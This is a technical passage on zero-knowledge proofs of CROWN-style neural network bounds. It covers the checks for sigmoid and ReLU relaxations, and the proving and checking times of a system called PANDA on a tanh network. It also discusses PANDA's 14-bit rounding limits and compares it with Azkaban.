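CROWN's upper line for the sigmoid on [−2, 2], with slope 0.204, passes this test. It touches the curve at −2 and 0.917, and is 0.055 above it at −0.917 and 2. The secant over the same interval fails because it is 0.041 below the curve at z₂ ≈ 1.068, the second point where their slopes are equal, which makes the product about −0.038.

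The checks for ReLU are simpler. The upper line must equal ReLU at both endpoints, and the lower line must pass through the origin with slope 0 or 1. A check for α-CROWN would accept any lower slope from 0 to 1.

For a four-layer tanh network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and about 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took 334 seconds on one processor core and checking it took 14 seconds. CROWN alone took 0.46 seconds. The tested code omits the steps that hide the weights. According to *Certified but Private*, adding them should increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

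PANDA doesn't solve the rounding problem. In most tests it stored each number in 14 bits, which allows only 16,384 different values, and looked up the activation function in a table at those values. In the sigmoid example, two of the four distances are exactly zero, so a rounding error could decide whether the line passes. PANDA's results differed from CROWN's by an average of 6.3 percent on the tanh network and 2.5 percent on a sigmoid network of the same size, but by at most 0.03 percent on the MNIST ReLU networks listed with them. It accepted every property that CROWN had proved in the tests, but there is no proof that a property it accepts also holds for the original network. Azkaban, another zero-knowledge system from 2026, bounds the rounding error with interval analysis, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce.
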